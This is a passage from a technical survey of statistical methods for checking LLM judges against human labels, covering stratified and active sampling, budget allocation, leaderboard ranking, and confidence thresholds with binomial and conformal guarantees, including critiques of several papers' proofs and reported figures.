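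In one simulation with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels, the uncertainty score underestimated the typical error by half in one region and overestimated it by a quarter in another. Active sampling was only as precise as uniform sampling with 1,213 labels, a loss of 13%. Robust sampling was as precise as uniform sampling with 1,491 labels, a gain of 6.5%. In both comparisons, uniform sampling also used predictions, not human labels alone.

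Li and colleagues also tested labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, on three tasks: finding right-leaning news articles, measuring how hedging affects politeness, and finding headlines with misinformation. They set π proportional to one minus GPT-4o's stated confidence. The model was often overconfident, so active sampling frequently produced wide intervals. Robust sampling was practically never worse than uniform or active sampling and was sometimes much better than both.

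Their theorem guarantees this only in large samples, and only if the mix the evaluator chooses approaches the best one. They acknowledge that choosing the allowed error poorly can leave the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it.

Robust sampling cannot help an evaluator who skips the random draw and asks people to check only the doubtful items. Suppose people label all 200 hard items in the example, and every judge error is a wrongful pass. The judge's pass rate is 8.5 points too high overall and 40 points too high on the hard items. If the evaluator subtracts those 40 points from the overall pass rate, as PPI would, the estimate is 31.5 points too low. If she corrects only the 200 verdicts that people checked, the estimate is still 4.5 points too high, because the errors on the easy items remain. Reweighting cannot fix this, because the easy items had no chance of selection. Annotators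 who skip items they find difficult cause a milder version of the problem, because those items' real chance of being labeled is then lower than the recorded one.

### Sampling within groups

An evaluator can also sort the items into groups, or strata, for instance by the judge's score, and decide in advance how many items people will label in each. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines this with PPI. The method corrects the judge separately in each group, using a λ chosen for that group, and weights the results by group size.

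The simplest way to divide the labels among groups is in proportion to group size. If each group's estimate is just the average of its human labels, the overall estimate is most precise when each group's share is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of those labels. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It is another form of the square-root rule, since a standard deviation is the square root of a variance.

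In the chatbot example, the judge marked 30% of answers as failures. People found failures in about 61% of those answers and 4% of the others, so the standard deviations of the human labels in the two groups are 0.49 and 0.20. Proportional allocation would give 60 of 200 labels to the answers marked as failures, while Neyman allocation gives them 102, which reduces the variance within the groups by about 18%. A yes-or-no judge gives every item in a group the same label, so its labels can't further improve the estimate within a group, and the overall estimate is the weighted average of the human labels.

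The evaluator does not know the standard deviations in advance, so Fisch and colleagues predict them from the judge's probabilities. An overconfident judge is therefore a risk here too.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured what each of these steps adds. They used three datasets of human preferences, with Mistral and Qwen models as judges, and AttributedQA, with an older automatic scorer as the judge. In AttributedQA, people decided whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. People labelled a quarter of the items in the main tests. The reference method sorted items into ten groups by judge score, sampled each group in proportion to its size and averaged only the human labels.

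Most of the error reduction came from sorting the items into score groups. Without these groups, the mean squared error of the human average was 7% to 62% higher on the preference datasets. After sorting, even the best possible linear correction, calculated using every human label, reduced the error by only 1.0% to 5.3%. Without sorting, a fitted correction reduced it by 5% to 38% on the preference datasets. Sorting and correcting mostly use the same information, so an evaluator who does one gains little from adding the other.

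Unequal allocation had larger effects in both directions. On AttributedQA it reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the best case, people gave identical labels to all the items in each of the five lowest-scoring groups, so moving labels from those groups to others did not add error. In the worst case, the rule cut the highest-scoring group's human labels from 25 to 5 because the scorer gave those answers a probability of acceptance close to 100%, although people had accepted only 77% of them.

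Liu and colleagues confirmed the role of confidence by altering the judges' probabilities. Making them more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

They also adapted robust sampling to AttributedQA. It beat uniform sampling with the same first batch of labels for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple stratified average for only four. This is the strongest evidence here against complicated active sampling, although robust sampling could do better with a judge that identifies its hard cases more reliably.

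A cautious method that learned the allocation from a first batch of human labels reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems compared with an allocation based on scores alone. However, its ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, because the first labels influenced which items people labelled next and were also used in the estimate.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups and the weighted average of the human labels. The number of groups should suit the number of labels available. In a test with 100 labels, one dataset was already divided into four task categories. Splitting each category into ten score groups left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each, and five score groups per category worked better.

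### Dividing a budget between people and the judge

These methods assume that the evaluator has already decided how many items people will label and how many the judge will grade. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive both numbers from the prices. Let c be the cost of a judge label divided by the cost of a human label. If all items have the same sampling probability, the best one is

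π = √( c × E[(Y − f)²] / { Var(Y) − E[(Y − f)²] } ).

This applies when the judge's mean squared error is below Var(Y)/(1 + c). Otherwise the judge is not worth using, and people should label everything. A cheaper or more accurate judge lowers π, so the evaluator spends less on human labels and covers more items.

For the chatbot judge, the mean squared error is 0.14 and Var(Y) is 0.16. If a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge label, people should label about 26% of the answers, and the evaluation costs only 6% less than one without the judge. If the evaluator first replaces the judge's marks with their expected human labels, 0.61 and 0.04, the mean squared error falls to 0.096. People should then label about 12% of the answers, and the saving rises to 30%. Angelopoulos and colleagues recalibrate their judges in a similar way before sampling.

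When the judge's accuracy varies between items, their best rule makes each item's labeling probability π proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a cut-off above which people label every item. Earlier rules could assign some items a probability above 1, and simply capping those at 1 would leave the other probabilities slightly wrong.

The rules depend on quantities that the evaluator has to estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues either borrowed them from similar evaluations or estimated them from 200 fully labelled items. If the borrowed values are wrong, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, because the evaluator knows the probability π that a person labels each item.

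With borrowed values, active sampling reached a typical error of five points on Chatbot Arena comparisons for about 40% of the usual cost. However, the "strong" rater in that test was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to imitate it, so the result shows how well a model can stand in for another model rather than for people.

A test on AttributedQA used human labels. Both the fixed rate and the active rule beat human labels alone, but the active rule was only slightly better than the fixed rate. A version given the judge's actual error on each item often did far better, so the main obstacle is the quality of the uncertainty scores. Yes-or-no labels also limit the possible gain, because an accurate judge makes few errors for people to concentrate on.

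### Ranking models from chosen comparisons

Public leaderboards face a related problem, since the platform chooses which two models to show a user. It may favour new models, close contests or popular systems, and it adjusts these choices as votes arrive. Even with many votes, the rankings can be very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the data were compatible with the top-listed model having any true rank from 1 to 29.

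Leaderboards often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one system beats the other. Real preferences may not follow this pattern. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If all pairs count equally, the three systems tie. But however many votes the platform collects, an unweighted fit puts A first and B last if most votes compare A with B, and B first and C last if most compare B with C.

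Sargent and colleagues weight each vote by 1/π, where π is now the probability that the platform would choose that pair at that moment. This restores the ranking in which all pairs count equally. Their method, PP-Rank, then adds a judge's predictions for every pair on a large pool of extra prompts and uses the human votes to correct them. Each pair has its own λ, so the judge's predictions can count heavily for some comparisons and not at all for others.

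In large samples, PP-Rank is never less precise than the same weighted method without the judge, and it gives confidence sets that cover all the models' ranks at once. The platform has to record its selection probabilities and keep some randomness in its choices. Sargent and colleagues show that a better judge reduces the random sampling needed, but that some is still needed when the judge is imperfect.

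In tests that combined real prompts, answers and judge scores with simulated elements, PP-Rank gave narrower intervals than human votes alone and established more of the rankings with confidence. In fully simulated data, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision, partly by letting the platform choose cheaper comparisons more often. However, Liu and colleagues found on AttributedQA that a method could reduce the error in individual systems' scores and still be worse at identifying the best system, because a ranking depends on the differences between systems.

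## How can a judge be held to a chosen level of human agreement?

An evaluator who needs to rely on individual verdicts can use selective evaluation, which accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence is at least a threshold τ. Raising τ usually reduces mistakes among the accepted verdicts, but also lowers the acceptance rate.

The confidence can be any score that tends to be higher when the judge is right, such as the probability that the judge gives to its own verdict. The score doesn't have to match the rate of human agreement, because the evaluator measures that rate on the calibration set. For example, a judge may report 0.95 on items where people agree with it only 80% of the time.

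Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied this idea to judges that compare two answers. They calibrate τ so that

P( judge agrees with the human label, given confidence ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − α,

and this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability in the formula is about new items, while the 1 − δ is about the calibration set. With α and δ both at 0.1, at least nine in ten calibration sets would give a threshold above which people agree with at least 90% of the verdicts. An evaluator has only one calibration set and can't tell whether it is one of the unlucky ones.

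### The binomial bound

If τ is set to the lowest threshold at which the judge disagreed with people on less than a share α of the calibration items, agreement on new items can fall short of the target. The lowest such threshold is often one where the sample happened to contain few disagreements. Jung and colleagues tried this method with GPT-4-turbo on pairs of summaries, aiming for 90% agreement. Agreement on the test items reached the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Setting τ at 0.9, as if the model's confidence were accurate, reached it in 42%.

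Their own method adds a margin for luck. Suppose the judge's confidence is at least τ on m calibration items, and people disagree with it on k of them. If the true disagreement rate above τ is R, then k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R. The upper bound on R is the largest value for which

P( Bin(m, R) ≤ k ) ≥ δ.

If the true disagreement rate were above this bound, the probability of seeing so few disagreements would be less than δ. The threshold passes if the bound is at most α.

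With no disagreements, the formula reduces to (1 − R)^m ≥ δ. To certify 90% agreement at δ = 0.1, the evaluator needs 0.9^m to be at most 0.1, so m must be at least 22. For 99% agreement, m must be at least 230. The table also covers samples with some disagreements.

| Disagreements | Accepted items needed for 90% agreement | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
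| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 |
| 5 | 91 | 184 | 926 |

Only accepted items count toward the 230, so the calibration set has to be larger. If the judge's confidence reaches τ on only a fifth of the items, an evaluator needs about 1,150 human labels to get 230 accepted items.

A strong judge may meet a modest agreement target without abstaining. On CheckerBench, Claude Opus 5 disagreed with the human majority on 44 of 600 items. The upper bound on its disagreement rate is about 8.9%. If the items were independent, an evaluator who had planned to test only the full set could therefore certify 90% agreement with no abstentions.

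### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

In the chatbot example, the judge disagreed with people on 28 of the 200 calibration answers. Suppose it also gave a confidence for each verdict, and the evaluator wants 90% agreement with δ = 0.1. She lists some confidence thresholds in advance and tests them from the highest down.

| τ | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
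| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.85 | 130 | 7 | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| 0.80 | 160 | 14 | 8.8% | 12.3% |

The bound exceeds 10% at 0.80, so she stops there and uses 0.85, the last threshold that passed. The judge then decides about 65% of the answers. Without the margin for luck, she would have chosen 0.80.

The proof in the appendix of *Trust or Escalate* has a gap. Jung and colleagues show that the bound holds with probability 1 − δ at any one fixed threshold, and then apply it to the threshold that calibration selected. This doesn't follow, because the same data determined both the bound and the choice of threshold. An evaluator who searched twenty thresholds freely and kept any that passed would have up to twenty chances to accept one that falls short of the chosen level of agreement. These chances overlap because the thresholds share many items, but the total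 risk can still be well above δ.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order, a procedure from clinical trials that Jung and colleagues already use, keeps the overall risk of choosing a bad threshold to at most δ, however long the list is. A threshold is bad if people would disagree with more than a share α of all the verdicts above it, in the whole population of items. Let τ* be the first bad threshold from the top of the list. Its position depends on the judge and the population, not on which items are in the calibration set. The evaluator stops at the first failure, so she can choose a bad threshold only if τ* passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, because τ* is a single fixed threshold.

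Jung and colleagues justify the fixed order by noting that disagreement falls almost steadily as confidence rises. The guarantee doesn't depend on this pattern, but without it the evaluator may stop early and miss good thresholds further down.

The guarantee requires her to set the list of thresholds beforehand. If she looked at the results and placed a threshold just above each disagreement, τ* would depend on the sample and the argument would fail. Restarting also breaks the guarantee. If the test fails at 0.99 and she starts again at 0.95, she gets a second chance to pass, and the risk can rise to 2δ.

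The list must also start at a threshold where the judge accepts enough items. Suppose the evaluator had started at 0.99, where the judge accepted 15 answers and got all of them right. The upper bound on the disagreement rate would be 14.2%, so the first test would fail and she would accept nothing, although the data support a threshold of 0.85. Jung and colleagues give 0.999 as an example of a starting value, which works only for a judge that is often that confident. It is safer to choose the starting value using the judge's confidence on the N items without human labels, which shows roughly how many calibration items each threshold will accept without revealing whether the verdicts are right. Starting where about 50 calibration items should qualify leaves room for one or two disagreements.

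An evaluator who wants to continue testing after a threshold fails can instead divide δ by the number of thresholds (a Bonferroni correction). With twenty thresholds, each test runs at 0.005, and certifying 90% agreement takes at least 51 accepted items without a disagreement instead of 22.

In experiments with 500 calibration items and δ = 0.1, Jung and colleagues' full method reached its target of 90% human agreement on summaries in 90.8% of 1,000 splits, while deciding 55.7% of the items. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, it succeeded in 91.0% of splits and decided 63.2% of the items. The experiments used a cascade of GPT-4-era models, in which cheaper judges send the cases they can't decide to more expensive ones. The success rates are only an approximate check, since agreement on a finite test set can miss the target even when the threshold meets it on the whole population.

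### Guarantees that hold on average

Some methods promise less about any one calibration set and accept more verdicts in return. Many of them build on *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which limits an expected loss. The evaluator gives each item a loss between 0 and 1 and chooses the lowest τ at which

( total loss on the calibration set + 1 ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for a new item with the worst possible loss. The expected loss on a new item is then at most α if the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely, and if raising τ never increases any item's loss.

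The expectation is an average over calibration sets as well as new items. If half of all calibration sets led to a loss of 2% and the other half to 18%, the guarantee would hold at α = 10%, although half of the evaluators would be well over the limit. Jung and colleagues' guarantee would rule this out at δ = 0.1, but it doesn't limit how bad the threshold can be for the remaining tenth of calibration sets.

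For a judge, the simplest loss is 1 if the evaluator accepts a verdict that people disagree with and 0 otherwise. Raising τ never adds such errors, so the loss meets the condition. In the chatbot example with α = 5%, the rule allows up to nine accepted errors among the 200 calibration items, so it selects τ = 0.85.

But this limits accepted errors as a share of all items, including those the judge leaves undecided. If the judge decides only a fifth of the items, errors on 5% of all items could mean a quarter of the accepted verdicts are wrong. To limit the error rate among accepted verdicts, the loss has to depend on how many correct verdicts the judge accepts. Raising τ can then increase that error rate by removing correct verdicts while the errors stay.

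### SCOPE

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, which appeared in February, use a loss of this kind. Each accepted error adds 1 − α to a running total and each accepted correct verdict subtracts α. Among the thresholds at which the total is −1 or less, the evaluator picks the one that accepts the most verdicts. This is the same as requiring

errors ≤ α × (accepted items) − 1.

At α = 10%, ten accepted verdicts without an error are enough for SCOPE, whereas the binomial bound requires 22. In the chatbot example, SCOPE's rule would allow 15 errors among the 160 answers accepted at τ = 0.80. There were 14, so SCOPE would choose this threshold and decide 80% of the answers instead of 65%.

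Badshah and colleagues' theorem about SCOPE is false as stated. They claim that, if the items are exchangeable, the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α on average over calibration sets. Suppose α is 10% and a judge is wrong on 20% of items whatever its confidence. In about 11% of calibration sets (0.8^10), the ten most confident verdicts will all be correct, and SCOPE will find a threshold that satisfies its rule. Whenever it accepts new verdicts from this judge, 20% of them are wrong on average, which is above α.

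The proof mistakenly treats the new item and the calibration items as interchangeable at the chosen threshold, even though only the calibration items were used to choose it. *Conformal Risk Control* avoids this problem by assuming that a higher τ never increases the loss. It also shows that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum for any α.

The paper also suggests modifying the losses to satisfy the condition, for example by replacing each item's loss at τ with its highest value at τ or any stricter threshold. This repair doesn't help SCOPE, because it removes all the credit for correct verdicts. The total could then never reach −1, and the judge would decide nothing.

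Two other 2026 papers explore weaker conditions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, which means roughly that a threshold chosen without the new item performs about as well as one chosen with it. The guarantee then includes an allowance for instability, which the evaluator can estimate for some kinds of loss. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) study thresholds chosen from a finite list and show that, with K thresholds, the average loss can exceed its limit by an amount of order √(log K / n).

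With 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration items, that expression is about 0.07, ignoring constants. In SCOPE, the excess in average loss would also understate the increase in the error rate among accepted verdicts, because the average includes undecided items. If the judge decides half of the items, an excess of 0.01 adds two percentage points to that error rate.

SCOPE did much better in practice than the counterexample suggests. Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 human comparisons from each of three benchmarks, used half for calibration, and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits. The judges were four open models from 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At α = 10%, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9%, compared with 12% to 27% when every verdict was accepted. The acceptance rate ranged from 25% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench to 98% for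 a larger one on RewardBench.

Averages this close to 10% suggest that the error rate exceeded the limit in many individual splits. A guarantee on average allows this, but an evaluator who takes "at most 10%" to apply to her own threshold would often be wrong.

Some of SCOPE's success comes from its confidence score. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so SCOPE shows each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities for the same answer. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, the average is 0.70, which counts as fairly uncertain. On MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 24.6% of the smallest judge's verdicts, while a simple rule based on the observed error rate accepted 10.2%. But that rule used the judge's ordinary probability as its confidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SCOPE's threshold rule. An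 evaluator could combine the two-order score with fixed-order testing to get the stronger guarantee as well.

### Choosing among more than two answers

A judge's confidence is a poorer guide to human agreement when it has to pick the best of many answers, because the judge spreads its probability over more options. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a stricter confidence threshold gave lower agreement than a looser one. When Qwen2.5-72B judged summaries, this happened for 14% of threshold pairs with five candidates and 34% with twenty.

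Their method, published in August, first narrows the candidates to a shortlist and then decides whether to accept the judge's choice from it:

1. For each calibration item, find where the judge ranked the answer that people preferred.
2. Choose the shortlist length so that it would have included the preferred answer often enough. With 200 items and a 10% limit on misses, the shortlist must include it for at least 181 of them.
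3. Using the calibration items where the shortlist contains the preferred answer, run the fixed-order test. The confidence is the gap between the judge's scores for its top two answers on the shortlist.

If the shortlist omits the preferred answer at most 10% of the time, and the judge chooses wrongly from at most 10% of the shortlists that include it, overall agreement is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

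This calculation needs an assumption beyond exchangeability, because the 10% limit on misses applies to all items and the evaluator cares only about the accepted ones. Li and colleagues assume that misses become no more common as the gap widens, and their data support this. For GPT-OSS-120B with ten candidate summaries, the shortlist missed the preferred answer on 7.1% of all items but only 0.3% of those with a gap of at least 0.8.

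The proof also mixes two kinds of guarantee. The limit on misses holds on average over calibration sets, while the limit from the fixed-order test holds with probability 1 − δ. Li and colleagues combine them as if both held for the evaluator's own calibration set, and they use the same items for both steps. The combined 81% guarantee is therefore not fully proved, although the small miss rates among accepted items suggest some margin in practice.

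With ten candidates and a target of 81%, the two-stage method using GPT-OSS-120B accepted 64% to 72% of items across four datasets and met the target in 95% to 97% of splits. A single fixed-order test with the same confidence measure accepted 50% to 58% of items and met the target in 72% to 79% of splits.

This comparison is open to doubt. Li and colleagues attribute the single test's failures to the broken relation between confidence and agreement. But fixed-order testing is valid even without that relation. Its absence should mainly affect how many verdicts the evaluator accepts. Noise in the test sets could explain some of the shortfall, but probably not the worst result, a success rate of 46.8% for Mistral-7B on Chatbot Arena.

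The published figures are also inconsistent. For that worst result, agreement averaged 74% across splits with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. At most 13% of the splits could then have exceeded 81%, whatever the shape of the distribution. In the single test of GPT-OSS-120B on summaries, agreement averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so at least 83% of splits must have exceeded the target, but the reported success rate is 76.4%. The printed algorithm also has an error. If the first threshold fails, τ stays at minus infinity, so the evaluator accepts every verdict instead of none.

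The human labels are also weaker than in the two-answer experiments. Where a question had too few answers, Li and colleagues added some written by other models. They counted the answer people had chosen most often in the original comparisons as the preferred one, so nobody had compared it with the added answers.

### Using judge labels to set the threshold

All these methods calibrate τ with the n human-labelled items alone. Semi-supervised risk control would also use the N items that have only judge labels, by applying the idea behind PPI to the disagreement rate. The evaluator needs a prediction of how likely people are to disagree with each verdict, which could come from the judge's confidence or from a second judge. At each threshold, she averages these predictions over the accepted items among the N and corrects the average by the mean prediction error on the accepted human-labelled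 items. She then computes an upper bound on the disagreement rate and tests the thresholds in a fixed order as before. The exact binomial bound no longer applies, so she needs either a normal approximation, which can be poor when there are few disagreements, or a wider bound that holds in small samples. As with PPI++, the reduction in human labels needed depends on the squared correlation between predicted and actual disagreement. This correlation is likely to be small among accepted verdicts, because the threshold has already removed most of the predictable errors. For example, if people disagree with 2% of the verdicts in one half of the accepted items and 12% in the other, a perfect prediction of these rates would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 4%. A second judge that makes different mistakes might predict disagreement better than the first judge's own confidence.

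## What happens to the cases a judge declines to decide?

An evaluator can pass an undecided item to a stronger judge, give the same judge more evidence, or send the item to a person. The number of undecided items depends on how well the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Why the confidence score matters

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 800 of 1,000 items and the evaluator wants 90% agreement on the verdicts she accepts. If every right verdict had a higher confidence score than every wrong one, she could accept all 800 right verdicts and 88 wrong ones, or 89% of the items. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, agreement would stay at 80% at every threshold, so she should accept none.

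A common measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Jung and colleagues found that two obvious scores did badly on AlpacaEval. For GPT-4-turbo, the probability the model assigned to its own verdict had an AUROC of 0.642, and the confidence figure it generated when prompted had an AUROC of 0.550. For the much smaller Mistral-7B, the first score had an AUROC of 0.457, which is worse than guessing.

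Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, asks the judge to imitate several people:

1. Collect five labelled examples from each of five human annotators.
2. Put one annotator's examples in the prompt, ask the judge to predict that person's choice on the new pair, and record the probability of each answer.
3. Repeat this for the other four annotators.
4. Average the five probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and the average is the confidence.

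If five simulated annotators give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.35, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.69, the average of the five. A single prompt might have given 0.95. When each item has only one human label, the evaluator can't tell the human annotators apart, so she gives each simulated annotator a different set of examples.

On AlpacaEval, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its actual agreement with people, from 0.217 to 0.095. Its AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.723, and Mistral-7B's rose from 0.457 to 0.632. The acceptance rate rises because confidence better separates the judgments that match people's from those that don't, since calibrating τ already allows for confidence that is too high throughout.

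Averaging over five different prompts explains about four fifths of the improvement on AlpacaEval. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, so that GPT-4-turbo had no human judgments to imitate, its calibration error still fell to 0.113 and its AUROC still rose to 0.705. Real labels mattered more on TL;DR, a set of summaries, where the AUROC was 0.731 with a plain prompt, 0.734 with random labels and 0.755 with real ones.

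### The cascade

Jung and colleagues use these scores in a cascade. The cheapest judge sees every item, and each later judge sees only the items that the earlier ones declined. Items that the last judge declines get no verdict. With three judges, the evaluator calibrates the thresholds as follows:

1. Run the fixed-order test for the cheapest judge on the whole calibration set, with an error level of δ/3 instead of δ.
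2. Remove the items that this judge accepts at its new threshold.
3. Test the second judge on the remaining items, again at δ/3.
4. Remove the items that the second judge accepts, and test the third judge on what is left.

Suppose the three judges decide 500, 300 and 200 items, and people disagree with 8%, 10% and 9% of their verdicts. That makes 88 disagreements in 1,000, or 8.8%. The total rate is an average of the judges' rates, weighted by how many items each one decides, so it can't exceed the highest of them. It can be above α only if at least one judge's rate is above α. Each judge's rate has at most a δ/3 chance of being above α, so the total rate has at most a δ chance.

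Dividing δ among the judges makes each test harder to pass. To certify 90% agreement with δ = 0.1, a single judge needs at least 22 accepted items with no disagreements, while each of three judges needs at least 33. In the chatbot example, a single judge could use a threshold of 0.85, where people disagreed with 7 of its 130 verdicts. As the first of three judges, it would fail at that threshold because the upper bound on its disagreement rate rises from 8.9% to just over 10%. The evaluator would have to use a threshold of 0.90, and the judge would decide 50% of the answers instead of 65%. The second judge would then have only 100 calibration items.

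### Reusing one calibration set

The proof assumes that these 100 items are a random sample of everything the first judge declines. This would be true if the evaluator had fixed the first threshold in advance, but she chose it using the same 200 answers. The test failed at 0.85 partly because people disagreed with four of the 30 verdicts whose confidence was between 0.85 and 0.90. The first judge declines those 30 answers, so they go into the second judge's calibration set. When a threshold fails the test, the first judge has usually made more errors just above it than in a typical sample, so the leftover items are not quite a random sample.

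The effect is probably small and may even make the evaluation more conservative. If the second judge does poorly on the same items as the first, its estimated disagreement rate will be slightly too high. If it is unusually accurate where the first judge is weak, the estimate will be too low, and the evaluator may accept a bad threshold more often than δ allows.

A separate calibration set for each judge would fix the proof but would take more human labels. Excluding answers between 0.85 and 0.90 from the second judge, both in calibration (where there are 30) and afterwards, would also fix it and take fewer labels. The first judge's test never used the 70 answers below 0.85, so they are still a random sample of such answers. New answers between 0.85 and 0.90 would go straight to people. In this example that is 15% of all answers, but a finer list of thresholds would narrow the excluded range.

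### Experiments with judges from 2024

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on TL;DR and Chatbot Arena. They also tested it on Auto-J, a smaller benchmark of chatbot answers that allows ties, with 392 calibration items instead of 500. Each cell in the table gives the acceptance rate, followed by the share of 1,000 random splits in which agreement on the test items reached the target.

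| Method | TL;DR, target 90% | Chatbot Arena, target 85% | Auto-J, target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with fixed-order tests | 55.7%; 90.8% | 63.2%; 91.0% | 42.6%; 90.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo, τ from the observed rate | 57.7%; 47.5% | 60.9%; 54.4% | 42.9%; 56.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo, τ equal to the target | 89.6%; 42.0% | 95.2%; 0.1% | 72.0%; 2.4% |
| Cascade, τ equal to the target | 64.6%; 0.0% | 79.7%; 0.3% | 84.4%; 0.8% |

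The cascade accepted about as many items as GPT-4-turbo did with a threshold based on the observed disagreement rate, but it met the target far more often. GPT-4-turbo made 17.5% of the cascade's accepted verdicts on Chatbot Arena and 43.5% on TL;DR, and the cheaper judges made the rest.

The comparison seems to change the confidence score as well as the test. Mistral-7B alone, with a threshold based on the observed rate, accepted 5.6% of the summaries. In the cascade, under a stricter test, it decided about 16% of them. A looser test can't accept fewer items with the same confidence score, so the baseline must have used a weaker score. None of the baselines is GPT-4-turbo alone with Simulated Annotators and fixed-order testing, so the results don't show whether starting with cheap judges lowers the acceptance rate.

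The average agreement is also surprisingly close to the target, at 85.8% on Chatbot Arena against a target of 85%. The cascade would have accepted about 316 of the 500 calibration items, and even a single test at δ = 0.1 would require people to agree with the judgments on about 88% of those. Three separate tests at δ/3 would require more. If the experiments followed the published procedure, the average should have been a few points higher.

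In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) reran the method with two cascades of open models, both ending with GPT-OSS-120B. With Simulated Annotators and a target of 85%, the cascades met the target in 37.0% to 90.8% of splits. The worst results were on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with human agreement. As with the similar results from Li and colleagues, that problem should only have lowered the acceptance rate. With plain probabilities as the confidence score, the two cascades accepted 59% and 72% of the HH-RLHF pairs and missed the target in all 1,000 splits. A valid test at δ = 0.1 would almost never fail every time, so the experiment probably departed from the procedure.

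The proposed remedy is to train a small neural network to predict, from the judge's answers to many prompts, whether people will agree with a verdict. This improved the confidence score. For Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, the AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.67, and the cascades accepted up to six percentage points more items than with Simulated Annotators. But the network needs the judge's answer for every subset of each simulated annotator's five examples, or 155 prompts per item. It also needs about 3,000 training examples labeled with human preferences for each dataset. Even then, the success rate was below 90% in six of the eight tests.

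### What a cascade costs

Jung and colleagues measured costs on Chatbot Arena relative to running GPT-4-turbo once on every pair, counting only calls to OpenAI's models. With a target of 85% and five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as that single pass, compared with 5 times for GPT-4-turbo alone. Using one simulated annotator instead of five cut the cascade's cost by more than three quarters, to 0.66 times the single pass, and lowered the share of pairs it accepted from 63.2% to 60.9%.

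A lower target makes the cascade much cheaper because fewer pairs reach GPT-4-turbo. With an 80% target and one simulated annotator, the relative cost was 0.22 and the cascade accepted 77.6% of the pairs. A weaker cascade with the open model Mixtral-8x7B and no GPT-4-turbo reduced the relative cost to 0.13 but accepted only 68.3%.

Whether the weaker cascade is worth it depends on what happens to the undecided pairs. On 10,000 pairs, it would save the price of about 890 GPT-4-turbo verdicts but leave about 930 more pairs undecided. If people label those additional pairs, the weaker cascade costs more unless a human label is cheaper than a GPT-4-turbo verdict.

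Cascades can still save money with current judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades matched the best language-model judge on seven sets of human-graded items at 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost.

### Giving the judge more evidence

A stronger judge may not help if the first one is unsure because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the same judge look up the fact. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is below one threshold, the system searches the web with the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the judge's new confidence is below a second threshold, it abstains.

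Jung and colleagues' cascade requires each judge to meet the limit separately. Badshah and colleagues pool the accepted verdicts from both stages and apply one binomial bound to the total. Pooling avoids dividing δ between the stages and lets a very accurate stage make up for a less accurate one.

The experiments tested small open judges on four sets of trivia and search questions, with 1,000 calibration items, α = 20% and δ = 0.05. When Qwen3-8B graded its own answers, the option to search raised the acceptance rate from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open, which contains real search queries, and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

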